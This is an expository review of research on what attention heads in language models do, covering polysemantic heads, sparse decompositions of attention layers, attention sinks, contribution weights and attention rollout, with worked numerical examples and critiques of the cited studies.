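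Tokens that look different to a reader can still produce similar queries and keys, so the three behaviors might be one. Luger and colleagues checked this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They applied it to the head's queries, keys and outputs, and in all three the behaviors formed separate clusters. That made the researchers fairly confident that the head is polysemantic. They use the method to generate hypotheses rather than test them, because the directions with the most variation aren't always the ones that affect the attention score.

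When they broke this head's scores down into contributions from pairs of features, a feature for the token *1* matched features for the three-digit endings, as expected if the head responded to all years from 1000 to 1999 alike. But when they tried different years in turn in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the examples nor the feature pairs had revealed this cutoff.

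Another head was known to help answer multiple-choice questions by drawing on the correct option and copying its label. In general text, none of the passages that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud, with no clusters to suggest separate behaviors.

The feature pairs did suggest a common pattern. In a multiple-choice question, a sentiment-classification task and a dialogue between two speakers, the key side had a feature marking some content as relevant. The query side had a feature indicating that the model was about to produce such content, and the OV circuit copied the content the head attended to. The features differed in each case, so this could be one general role or several roles with the same structure.

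To find out, Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix mapped to nearly the same direction. They found other markers of relevant content, which were nearly at right angles to one another in the residual stream, so the key matrix had aligned them. In the same analysis of the line-width head, by contrast, the closest neighbors of a years feature were all about years. Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single role, but they looked at only a handful of examples and had no description of that role precise enough to test.

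The third head is in a middle layer and attends mostly between places, people and teams. From *Madrid* it attends to Messi rather than Modrić, even though only Modrić played for Real Madrid. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each placed five cities in one country, when one of the five was foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended from the country's token more strongly to the foreign city than to any of the others.

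The head's matrices produce this effect. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). The average is −0.47 between the head's queries for countries and its keys for their own cities, and 0.01 for cities elsewhere. A country's own cities therefore get low scores, and the softmax shifts weight from them to the city that doesn't belong. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression.

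The head's role is much less clear on ordinary text. Some passages that activated it had nothing to do with places, and in others all the places came from one region, with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places. The 98% figure is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but they wrote the test sentences to bring it out, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the head's behavior the mechanism accounts for.

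### Several roles without superposition

Heads aren't the only components with mixed roles. Suppose a neuron in a feed-forward layer responds both to academic citations and to Korean text. A neuron can write only one thing, a fixed vector $u$ multiplied by its activation $a$. A head writes a combination of many vectors, one for each entry of its mixed vector $r$:

$$\text{neuron: } a\,u\qquad\qquad \text{head: } r_1w_1+r_2w_2+\dots+r_dw_d$$

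where $w_1$ to $w_d$ are the columns of the head's output matrix. If the neuron's activation is 3, later layers receive $3u$ whether the text was a citation or Korean. They can tell the two apart only by combining this neuron with others. The model has then spread its features over overlapping sets of neurons, which is superposition.

A single head can produce distinct outputs for different roles without help from other heads. Suppose its mixed vector has two entries, and it produces (1, 0) for a year and (0, 1) for a long word. It then writes $w_1$ for the year and $w_2$ for the long word, and a later layer can read either without using another head's output. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can therefore be polysemantic with or without superposition, and they don't know which is true of the line-width head. If there is no superposition, one could in principle separate its three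 behaviors by analyzing that head alone; otherwise, one would also have to find the other heads that share them.

### How common mixed heads are

One estimate covers all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, used small networks that learn to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features from a large set. They trained one for each attention layer, on the mixed vectors of all twelve heads laid end to end:

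$$z\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Here $z$ is the long vector, $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how active that feature is. On most tokens, $f_i$ is zero for most features. Like $z$, each $d_i$ has one block of entries per head, and the norm of a block indicates how much of the feature comes from that head.

Kissane and colleagues then examined the ten features most strongly associated with each head. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads have at least two roles. Head 10.2, for example, seemed to copy digits from earlier in the text and to complete the random-looking strings at the end of web addresses. They wrote test texts for both tasks, and in each case removing head 10.2 did more harm than removing any other head in its layer.

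That is convincing for head 10.2, but the 90% figure depends on human judgments about whether ten features are related. Someone who applied the same method to the answer-selection head might find features for option labels, sentiments and speakers' names, and count the head as polysemantic. Kissane and colleagues also warn that a sample of ten features could hide a pattern that connects them.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* reports similar results for a larger model, Mistral-7B. Using 100 passages from four novels, it measured how each head divided its non-sink weight among twelve operations, such as drawing on the previous token or on an earlier copy of the current one. In the median head, the leading operation accounted for only 23% of that weight. By this measure, 1 head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse.

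The categories explain some of this. Several are ranges of distance, such as 2 to 8 or 9 to 16 tokens back. A head that linked verbs to their subjects would look diffuse, because a subject can be two tokens away in one sentence and twelve in the next. With the census's twelve operations merged into four families, 191 heads were almost purely local. But 674 still combined nearby tokens with distant ones, so the categories can't account for the whole result.

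A head with a diffuse attention pattern can also have a single role. The first-layer heads that summarize the surrounding text, for example, must spread their attention widely to do so. The census examined only attention weights, not the heads' outputs or the effect of removing heads.

### When the same head matters only sometimes

A head's role might also depend on what the other heads are doing. In *Causal Head Gating* (2025), Nam, Conklin and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate, an adjustable number between 0 and 1. They tuned only the gates to make the model as good as possible at a task.

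They tuned the gates once with slight pressure toward 1 and once toward 0. If a head's gate stayed near 1 both times, the head helped with the task. If it stayed near 0 both times, the head interfered with the task. If it followed the pressure, the head made little difference. They tested four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three kinds of task, repeating each test ten times with different random seeds.

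Across the tasks, 84.0% of heads helped or hindered in at least one run, but few did so consistently. The ranges in this table cover the four models:

| Task | Heads that helped in every run | Heads that helped in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
| Math | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

On syntax, 25.6% of heads helped in a typical run. If the same heads had helped every time, the share that helped at least once and the share that helped in every run would both be about 26%. If the helpful heads had varied at random between runs, those shares would be about 95% and almost zero. The syntax results are closer to the random case, while on math a more stable core of heads helped across runs.

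Nam and colleagues suggest that heads may not have fixed, modular roles and instead take part in overlapping groups. But their runs differed only in their random seeds. Suppose two heads both copy names and the task needs only one of them. One run might keep the first head and another the second, so each head would help in only some runs even though both always copy names.

Some heads switched between helping and hindering. In the smallest model, 72.1% of heads helped with syntax in at least one run and 57.2% hindered in at least one, so at least 29% must have done both. This too is compatible with a single role. A copy-suppression head might help when other heads copy too much and hinder when a run has weakened those heads. The experiment is good evidence that a head's usefulness depends on the other heads, but weak evidence that a head has several roles.

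*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the heads that perform retrieval change from one token to the next. It lists the heads whose largest attention weight is on the right token at each step of the answer, instead of averaging each head's retrieval score over many tests. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads qualified at a typical step, and 238 qualified at least once.

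Lin and colleagues compared these changing lists with a fixed list of the 20 best retrieval heads, using Jaccard similarity, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The similarity averaged 0.35, and it fell to 0.12 with a fixed list of 100 heads. They see this drop as confirmation that the active heads aren't just rotating within a somewhat larger fixed pool.

I think the numbers support the opposite conclusion. If all 13 active heads were always on the list of 100, the similarity would be 13/100, or 0.13, so 0.12 is close to the highest possible value. Even the 0.35 for the shorter list means roughly eight or nine of the 13 active heads were on it. Most retrieval in this model seems to come from a pool of about a hundred heads, with different ones active at different times and heads outside the pool occasionally contributing.

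The scoring also exaggerates the turnover. A head with a weight of 0.40 on the right token counts as retrieving if its next-largest weight is 0.39, but not if another token gets 0.41.

Lin and colleagues have stronger evidence that the heads active at a given step matter at that step. They ran the model once to identify the active heads, then masked those heads and ran the step again. Accuracy fell much further than when they masked the same number of heads from the fixed list. Other good retrieval heads partly compensated, but with 20 active heads masked, accuracy dropped from 100% to zero. The comparison is biased toward the step-by-step lists, because they were drawn up after seeing which token the model was about to produce.

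A fairer test used a small network to predict the five most useful heads at each step of a question-answering task. The predicted heads did better than five fixed heads in four of five models. They raised the F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, from 0.51 to 0.56 in Llama-3.1-8B, but lowered it from 0.54 to 0.50 in Llama-3.2-3B.

A head may still have a stable role even if it is inactive most of the time, like a smoke alarm. But a high average retrieval score is a poor guide to whether the head is retrieving anything at a particular word.

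### One role described too narrowly

Some heads may look specialized, or like mixtures of specialties, because researchers tested them on narrow tasks. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied a case where this seems to have happened. After *The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is*, a model may give *Tokyo* more probability than it would have without the first sentence. Earlier researchers looked for heads whose removal reduces this effect. They found largely different heads for different relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, and concluded that the heads were mostly relation-specific.

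Zheng and Shi repeated the search in Llama-3.1-8B for 19 relations, selecting 80 heads each time, and then selected 80 heads using all the relations together. They measured how far removing a set of heads undid the damage. If the distracting sentence cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 2 and removing the heads raised it by 2, the recovery was 1. The set from the mixed search had an average recovery of 1.46, slightly better than the 1.40 for sets chosen specifically for each relation. (Above 1, the model favors the right answer even more than it did without the distraction.)

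Of the 80 heads from the mixed search, 75 also appeared in at least one of the searches on a single relation, but 19 random selections of 80 heads from 1,024 would be expected to include about 63 of them. The average overlap is better evidence. A set chosen for one relation shared on average about 33 heads with the mixed set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. A set of 80 heads that rarely turned up in the searches had almost no effect, with a recovery of 0.08.

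So the searches on single relations had largely been finding the same general-purpose heads. But some specialization remained, since more than half of the heads chosen for a typical relation were not in the mixed set, and a set still worked best on the relation it came from. Zheng and Shi removed heads in groups, so their results can't show that any single head has only one role.

Translating *it* into German requires linking the pronoun to the noun it refers to, because the German pronoun depends on that noun's gender. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* forced heads to put 99% of their attention weight on a chosen word and tested whether the model then chose the right translation more often. Some heads were general-purpose, improving the model's choices for several different links between words. A head that passes on information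 from whichever word it attends to would behave this way, and it would have one role rather than several. But the weight a head normally gave to a link didn't reliably predict how much forcing it would help the model, so the method may show what a head could do rather than what it usually does.

To tell whether the line-width head has several roles or one broad role, Luger and colleagues suggest looking for three smaller heads that each reproduce one behavior and together reproduce the original. Finding them would be strong evidence that the behaviors are separable, but I doubt it would be enough to show that they are different roles. One could also split a general copying head into one that copies nouns and one that copies verbs, and it would be odd to conclude that the original had two unrelated roles.

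A better sign of a single role is that a description based on some kinds of text correctly predicts the head's behavior on others. A description of the answer-selection head based on multiple-choice questions should also predict what it does in dialogues, whereas knowing how the line-width head handles newlines doesn't help predict what it does with *1776*. The description also has to be specific enough that it could be proven wrong. "Attends to relevant content" fits almost any attention pattern after the fact, while a useful description would predict which of two plausible words gets more weight.

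A researcher could also intervene on a multiple-choice question by replacing the feature that marks the correct option with the one that marks relevant content in a sentiment task. If the head has one general role, it should still attend to the correct option. The two features are similar after the key matrix is applied, which suggests that it would, though the rest of the key could make a difference.

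Even without such experiments, researchers can now easily examine how a head behaves on general text before naming it. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced a public version of the tool in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, covering more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

### Looking for better units than heads

If many heads have mixed roles, the head may be the wrong unit to study. One alternative is the features extracted by Kissane and colleagues, since a feature can draw on several heads, each of which can contribute to many features. They judged about 80% of a random sample of features from GPT-2 small to be interpretable. When they replaced the real vectors with the reconstructed ones, the model kept 76% to 99% of the benefit of an attention layer, depending on the layer.

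Wang and colleagues had left open how the model represents the position of the repeated name in the circuit for *Mary* and *John*. These features suggested that the model represents it by whether the name came before or after the word *and*.

Kissane and colleagues tested this on the layers containing the induction heads. They replaced those layers' outputs at the repeated name with outputs from sentences with different names and extra filler, but kept the name on the same side of *and*. The model retained 93% of its preference for the right name, measured against deleting the outputs. When they changed only *and* to *alongside*, it retained 43%.

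The features show what an attention layer writes, but not why it drew on one position rather than another. Jermyn and colleagues developed multi-token transcoders, which provide part of that explanation. Each transcoder feature detects something at the source position, writes a vector at the destination, and connects the two through its own combination of the layer's existing attention patterns. One feature drew on surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s.

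Jermyn and colleagues also used transcoders to look for attention superposition, in which behaviors are spread across several overlapping heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The features also connected unrelated tokens more often. They took these results as moderate evidence for superposition.

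*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained replacement for the whole attention layer. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, about 6,000 narrow units replace each layer's 12 heads, with only 64 active at a time. Groups of units share the same attention weights, but each unit's OV circuit reads only one direction from the residual stream and writes only one direction back to it.

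They did the same for Llama-3.1-8B, where some units handle arithmetic. On *36+62=*, three units deal with the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

He and colleagues regard it as evidence for attention superposition that about a quarter of the units they found draw on more than one of the original heads. A year later, Luger and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed an example in a real language model. The two groups seem to have different standards. Luger and colleagues want a behavior that is hard to understand in any one head and becomes clear only when one looks at several together.

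One of He and colleagues' own examples would fail that test. The unit predicts a repeated *you* and draws almost equally on two heads in layer 5, but both are recognizable induction heads, so each could be understood alone. Transcoders do worse when their features are restricted to one head, but that would also be expected if several heads simply did the same job. There is good evidence that behaviors can involve several heads, but whether behaviors overlap in heads the way features overlap in neurons remains open.

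Behaviors may also involve several layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of two layers together, and it needed only about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders to reach the same accuracy. If behaviors do span layers, decomposing one layer at a time will miss part of them.

The replacement units also have practical problems. He and colleagues wanted each unit to have its own simple QK circuit, but shrinking the circuits hurt performance, so the units in a group share a full-sized one. Most units were also inactive, as were most features from attention-output autoencoders. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) may help explain this inactivity. It reports that the outputs of attention layers have a low-rank structure, meaning they mostly vary along fewer directions than their size allows, and presents this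 as a challenge for methods of this kind.

### When the right unit is still hard to describe

All three methods use units that each write in a single direction, which suits narrow behaviors but splits up broad ones. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features, each for a different predicted token, such as *board* after a repeated *black*. Yet an induction head seems to do one thing, whatever the words are. Luger and colleagues note that these methods may split copying into many features when it would make more sense as a single behavior. The number of roles a researcher finds therefore depends partly on the size of the method's units.

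To see whether behaviors have a natural size, Jermyn and colleagues grouped transcoder features that rely on the same blend of heads, since these may be parts of one larger behavior. They thought they might find many small groups for behaviors like completing set phrases and a few large ones for copying. Instead, the group sizes varied smoothly, with no obvious cutoff.

The QK side is harder still. One can write a head's attention score as a sum of products:

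$$\text{score}_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^{R}(a_k\cdot x_i)(b_k\cdot x_j)$$

Each $a_k$ picks out a property at position $i$, where the query comes from, and each $b_k$ picks out a property at position $j$, where the key comes from. The smallest possible $R$ is the rank of the QK circuit. If the rank is 1, the description can be short, such as "attends from the end of a year to a 1". A head with 64-entry queries can have a rank of up to 64, and the terms can reinforce or cancel one another. Induction seems to need many terms, because the head has to match each of thousands of different tokens with an earlier copy of the same token.

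Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from rank-1 pieces but couldn't get a close match with a reasonable number of pieces. About a thousand pieces related to induction accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. The researchers suspected that rank-1 pieces were too small. Luger and colleagues think many behaviors might fit in a rank of 2 to 6, which people could probably interpret, but that some may need nearly the full rank of a head.

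Even a complete list of these terms would leave out the competition between positions. A head can follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is there, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score than B. Luger and colleagues examined one pair of positions at a time, so they would not have seen such a rule.

The answer-selection head may be the correct unit of analysis and still be too complicated to describe easily. If it has one role, splitting it further would only hide what its parts have in common, but leaving it whole means explaining a high-rank match between many kinds of relevant content and many kinds of upcoming output. Luger and colleagues would like someone to work out one such head in full, with a description that holds across ordinary text, but they say they are far from that for this one.

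## What an attention weight measures

Researchers usually begin with attention weights when they work out what a head does. Induction scores and retrieval scores, for example, both depend on where a head's weight falls. An attention weight has an exact meaning, which is narrower than these uses suggest: it is the number that multiplies one position's value vector in one head's mix. If $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $v_j$ is the value vector at $j$, then

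$$\text{mix}_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

The weight tells us nothing about the length or direction of the vector it multiplies. Suppose a head gives one position a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, and their value vectors are (0.1, 0) and (0, 10):

$$0.9\,(0.1,\,0)+0.1\,(0,\,10)=(0.09,\ 1.0)$$

The position with a tenth of the weight supplies nearly all of the result.

The output matrix could reverse this by erasing the second entry and keeping the first, so that everything the head writes comes from the position with weight 0.9. Another head in the same layer might cancel that output by writing the opposite vector, or later layers might never read that direction of the residual stream. Ranking positions by weight is safe only if these other factors are about equal, and in language models they are often very unequal, most obviously at the first token.

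### How attention sinks came to light

A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. This store fills up on a very long text. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that saving space by keeping only the most recent entries makes the model's predictions much worse. When Llama-2-13B processed a book of 65,000 tokens with only the latest 1,024 in store, its perplexity was 5,158. Keeping the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40.

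The opening words of a book can hardly matter much to a sentence 60,000 tokens later. When Xiao and colleagues replaced those words with four line breaks, perplexity was still only 5.60, so the model needed tokens at those positions but not those particular words. In a smaller Llama-2 model, they found that heads in all but the first two layers gave the first token a large share of their weight. They called such tokens attention sinks.

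They attribute this to the requirement that the weights in a row sum to 1, even when a head has nothing useful to move. If a head's scores at *good* are 0 for each of *not*, *very* and *good*, it gives each a third of the weight and produces a mix of (1, 1), whether or not that helps. If another token is added in front, with a score of 5 and a value vector of (0, 0), it takes 98% of the weight, since $e^5$ is about 148, and the mix shrinks to (0.02, 0.02). The first token is convenient for this because, with a causal mask, it is the only one that every position can attend to.

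The example also shows why dropping the first tokens did so much harm. Removing the extra token returns its 98% of the attention weight to the other three, and the unwanted (1, 1) comes back. Setting its value vector to zero would change nothing, because it is already zero. A token can therefore be essential to a head while supplying none of the content the head moves.

### What causes sinks, and what they are good for

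Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, tested this explanation by training small models with altered attention. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 0.3 of the weight on average, which was true of 18% of heads in a standard model. They then gave every head an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero. With this change, 73% of heads had a sink on the extra key and none had one on the first token, while the model predicted text about as well as before. When they replaced the zero with a fixed vector of large enough magnitude, the sinks moved back to the first token. Heads evidently work best when they can put spare weight somewhere that adds little to their output.

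A second experiment tested the sum-to-one requirement directly. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others. Sinks almost disappeared, remaining in only 0.4% of heads. When they divided the sigmoid values by their total, so that each row summed to 1 again, sinks returned in 30% of heads. In models with a billion parameters, sinks fell from 45% of heads with the softmax to about 2% with the sigmoid without this division, though predictions were slightly worse.

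In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) suggest that training favors sinks because they keep a deep model from blending its tokens together. Dong and colleagues had proved that repeated averaging makes the vectors at all positions alike. A head that puts its weight on a token with a short value vector mixes in very little, which may limit this effect.

One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B puts its weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, it puts its weight on the special token that marks the start of the text. In the plotted example, the start token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

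The evidence that attention sinks limit mixing across a whole model is weaker. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a text, such as *greatest* to *best*, and found that the change spread much further through Gemma without the start token. But in small models they trained with a start token always in place, removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on its start token as heavily, the change may have spread further partly because removing the token broke the model.

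Their account also predicts more sinks in models trained on longer texts and in larger models. They found almost no sinks in small models trained on stretches of 128 tokens, and many in those trained on much longer stretches. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.8 rose from 46% with 8 billion parameters to 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion. The prediction about size is less secure, because Gu and colleagues, using their lower cutoff, had seen sinks grow with size in only one of five model families.

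A sink's value vector can differ from those of other tokens in direction as well as length. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the first token's value vectors tend to point somewhat away from those of other tokens, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, compared with 0.2 among the other tokens. Shrinking the first token's value vectors toward zero in the layers with sinks steadily raised perplexity, which wouldn't happen if the vectors contributed nothing.

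They suggest that a sink cancels the small, unwanted contributions that add up across many tokens with low weights. Suppose the other tokens' values average (1, 1) and the sink's value is (−0.25, −0.25). With 80% of the weight on the sink, the two cancel exactly, but with 100% the head outputs (−0.25, −0.25). The output of such a head is therefore smallest when some of the weight is on other tokens. Consistent with this, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that head outputs were smallest at sink weights well below 1.

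### Does a head attend to a sink?

If "attends to" refers to the operation, every head that can reach the first token attends to it. Heads also clearly attend to the first token in the sense of giving it weight. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that it received an average weight of 0.71 in Llama-3.1-8B.

How well an attention weight describes a head's role depends on what the head writes to the residual stream. The head in Gemma that detects apostrophes puts most of its weight on the start token, but calling it a start-token head would be misleading, because its role shows in the few rows where the weight goes elsewhere.

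Other sinks do add something to a head's output. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) studies vision transformers, which process image patches instead of words. It defines a sink by its weight alone and distinguishes two mechanisms. A null sink has a value vector near zero, so a head can use it to write almost nothing. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary length, so the head adds nearly the same vector at every position that draws on it.

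Null sinks and broadcast sinks produce the same bright stripe in an attention pattern, but they respond differently to intervention. Setting a null sink's value to zero barely changed the model's final vectors, while preventing heads from attending to it changed them considerably, as in the example with the extra token. For broadcast sinks, both interventions had large effects. Replacing a broadcast sink's value with one from another image did much less harm than replacing it with an ordinary patch's value, so these sinks seem to distribute mostly the same content for every image.

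Fesser and colleagues also trained a model with gates that let heads reduce their own output directly. Null sinks vanished, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. This suggests that some sinks do more than hold spare weight, since the gates should have made sinks unnecessary for that purpose. These results come from vision models, so they don't show how common broadcast sinks are in language models.

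Ignoring the first token isn't enough to deal with attention sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes weaker sinks in 11 model families that appear in the middle layers and last for a varying number of layers. In a multilingual translation system, *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found that language tags and punctuation drew the weight because of their identity, not their position. "Attention sink" also names a pattern of weights that several mechanisms can produce. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced that model's sinks to several components, each of which is unnecessary for sinks in at least one other model.

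### Adding length and direction

If weights mislead because they leave out the value vectors, one remedy is to put the vectors back. Let $\tilde v_j=W_OW_Vx_j$ be the vector that the head would write if it gave position $j$ all its weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured each position's contribution by the length of what it adds:

$$\lVert A_{ij}\,\tilde v_j\rVert$$

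In the example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the lengths are 0.09 and 1.0 if the output matrix changes nothing. By this measure, the position with a weight of 0.1 supplies 92% of the total.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT, in which many heads put most of their weight on a separator token between passages. Earlier researchers had guessed that this was a way of doing nothing, but the weights alone weren't enough to confirm it. The vector lengths confirmed it. The separator had large weights but short vectors, and the larger its weight, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). BERT also reduced the influence of common words through the lengths of their vectors. Rarer words had longer vectors, with a correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector's length, while weight had almost no correlation with frequency.

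Translation allows an independent check because people can judge which words correspond. In a German-to-English system, Kobayashi and colleagues matched each English word to the German word with the largest weight, and then to the one with the largest contribution. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using weights and 25.0% using contributions. Two programs built for word alignment had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.

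Length still ignores direction. Suppose three positions add (1, 0), (−0.6, 0) and (0, 0.2) to a head's output. The total is (0.4, 0.2). By length, the second position is an important contributor, although it cancels most of what the first one adds. Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore multiply three factors:

$$c_{ij}=A_{ij}\times\frac{\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\times\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

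Here $o_i$ is the output at position $i$, and the factors are the weight, the relative length of the vector, and its alignment with the output. In the three-position example, the contributions are 2, −1.2 and 0.2. Like attention weights, they sum to 1, but they can be negative or greater than 1. If $o_i$ is the output of the whole layer rather than of one head, the measure also depends on the layer's other heads.

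To test the measure, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then set the vectors of either the top-ranked or the bottom-ranked tokens to zero. If a ranking is good, removing the top tokens should make the model much worse, while removing the bottom ones should have little effect. On math word problems, contribution weights did better than raw weights and length-based measures in both tests, in every model and at every removal rate. Raw weights did worst, and adding alignment improved the results most.

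But Cunningham and Muça Cirone had protected attention sinks from removal. When they lifted that protection, removing the tokens with the largest raw weights made the models collapse at once, while removing those with the largest contribution weights did gradual damage. The first test counts greater damage in favor of a ranking, so raw weights would have won it. Cunningham and Muça Cirone reply that sinks hold the model together structurally but carry no meaning. That is a fair reason to exclude sinks if the question is which words matter, but it also means that a low contribution weight doesn't make a token safe to remove.

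For tokens after the first, weight alone accounted for 45% of the variation in contribution in Llama-3.1-8B, and weight combined with alignment accounted for 83%. For the first token, weight alone accounted for only 8%. Its average contribution was 0.14, a fifth of its average weight. (They print exactly the same figures for a 3-billion-parameter model, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.)

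Contribution weights account for most of what attention weights omit, but they measure only what each position contributes to the output of one layer. If later layers use only the first entry of (0.09, 1.0), the position that supplied 99% of the output by this measure has no further effect.

### A position is not a word

In the first layer, the vector at a position contains little besides the token there and its place in the text. In deeper layers, it also contains information that earlier heads have moved there from other positions. A large weight in a deeper layer therefore shows which position the head drew from, but not which word the information originally came from.

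One example is the head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that gave a weight of 0.87 to the word *a*. The same head attends from *Madrid* to Messi and not Modrić. Luger and colleagues split its score from *Ivory* to *a* into contributions from pairs of features. The largest came from an Ivory Coast feature at *Ivory* and a Zambia feature at *a*, an unexpected feature to find on an article.

An earlier head had moved the information from *chikumbuso*, the name of a Zambian charity, to *a*, and a later head then moved it from *a* to *Ivory*. Someone who saw only the second step would conclude that the later head was using information about the article *a* itself.

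This doesn't fully account for the weight. The head seems to respond to a country that clashes with Zambia, but other African countries clash with it just as much and typically produced a much lower weight. Something more specific to *Ivory Coast* must have raised the weight.

Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, describe a case in which a position holds something that no word in the text expresses. They gave the model lists in which no number repeats but the differences between consecutive numbers do. One list includes 411, 417, 409 and later ends with 444, 450. The steps from 411 to 417 and from 444 to 450 are both 6. The first was followed by a step of −8, so the number after 450 should be 442.

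From about the seventh layer on, a simple linear calculation could recover the −8 from the model's vector at 409. Chowdhury and colleagues then ran the model on a list containing only the number 100, copying in the vector from the position of 409 and the final position's queries from the original run. This raised the probability the model gave to 92, which is 100 − 8. A head that draws on the position of 409 at this point is retrieving the difference −8, even though the token there is 409.

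The experiment shows that the model can work this way, but not that it usually does. Chowdhury and colleagues ran it on 100 lists that the model had completed correctly. Across all their lists, the model's average error was 4.3. The steps range from −9 to 9, so repeating the last number would give an average error of about 5. The model therefore often failed to find the pattern or made some large mistakes.

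### Attention rollout

If information reaches a position in several steps, one could try to trace it back by combining the weights from every layer. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a simple way to do this, called attention rollout. They average the weights of all the heads in a layer to get one table, $A$. Each position also keeps its own earlier contents in the residual stream, so they count half of its new vector as coming from itself and half from attention. Then they multiply the tables for all the layers:

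$$\hat A=\tfrac12A+\tfrac12I,\qquad \text{rollout}=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}$$

where $I$ is the table in which every position draws only on itself. As *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains, this amounts to multiplying the weights along each path and adding up the paths.

Take *not very good* in a model with two layers. In the first layer, *good* gives *not* a weight of 0.6 and *very* gives it 0.5. In the second, *good* gives 0.1 to *not*, 0.1 to *very* and 0.8 to itself. Three paths lead from *not* to *good*:

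| First layer | Second layer | Product |
|---|---|---|
| *not* to *good* (0.30) | stays at *good* (0.90) | 0.27 |
| stays at *not* (1.00) | *not* to *good* (0.05) | 0.05 |
| *not* to *very* (0.25) | *very* to *good* (0.05) | 0.01 |

Rollout gives the token *not* a share of 0.33, although its weight in the second layer is only 0.1. The share is larger because rollout also counts the information from *not* that reached *good* in the first layer and stayed there.

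Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured how much the prediction changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's attention weights and 0.71 with rollout. On a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, they compared both methods with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word. The improvement there was negligible, from a correlation of 0.09 for raw weights to 0.13 for rollout.

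Rollout corrects for mixing but still wrongly treats each weight as the amount of information moved. It leaves out value vectors and feed-forward layers, and it assumes an even split between attention and the residual stream. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) shows how large the error can be. Rollout predicts that the 24 layers of the vision model DINOv2-L leave every image patch with nearly the same mixture of the input. Yet the model's vectors are good enough to identify what is at each point of an image, which would be impossible if the patches had become interchangeable.

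Sinks make this problem worse in language models. Suppose every position gives the first token a weight of 0.7 in every layer. Rollout halves this to 0.35, so each layer leaves the other tokens with 65% of the share they had before. After 12 layers, they have only 0.6% in total. Abnar and Zuidema warned that a causal mask would bias their method toward early tokens. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) later found that rollout in six models concentrated on a few unimportant tokens and looked much the same for different sentences.

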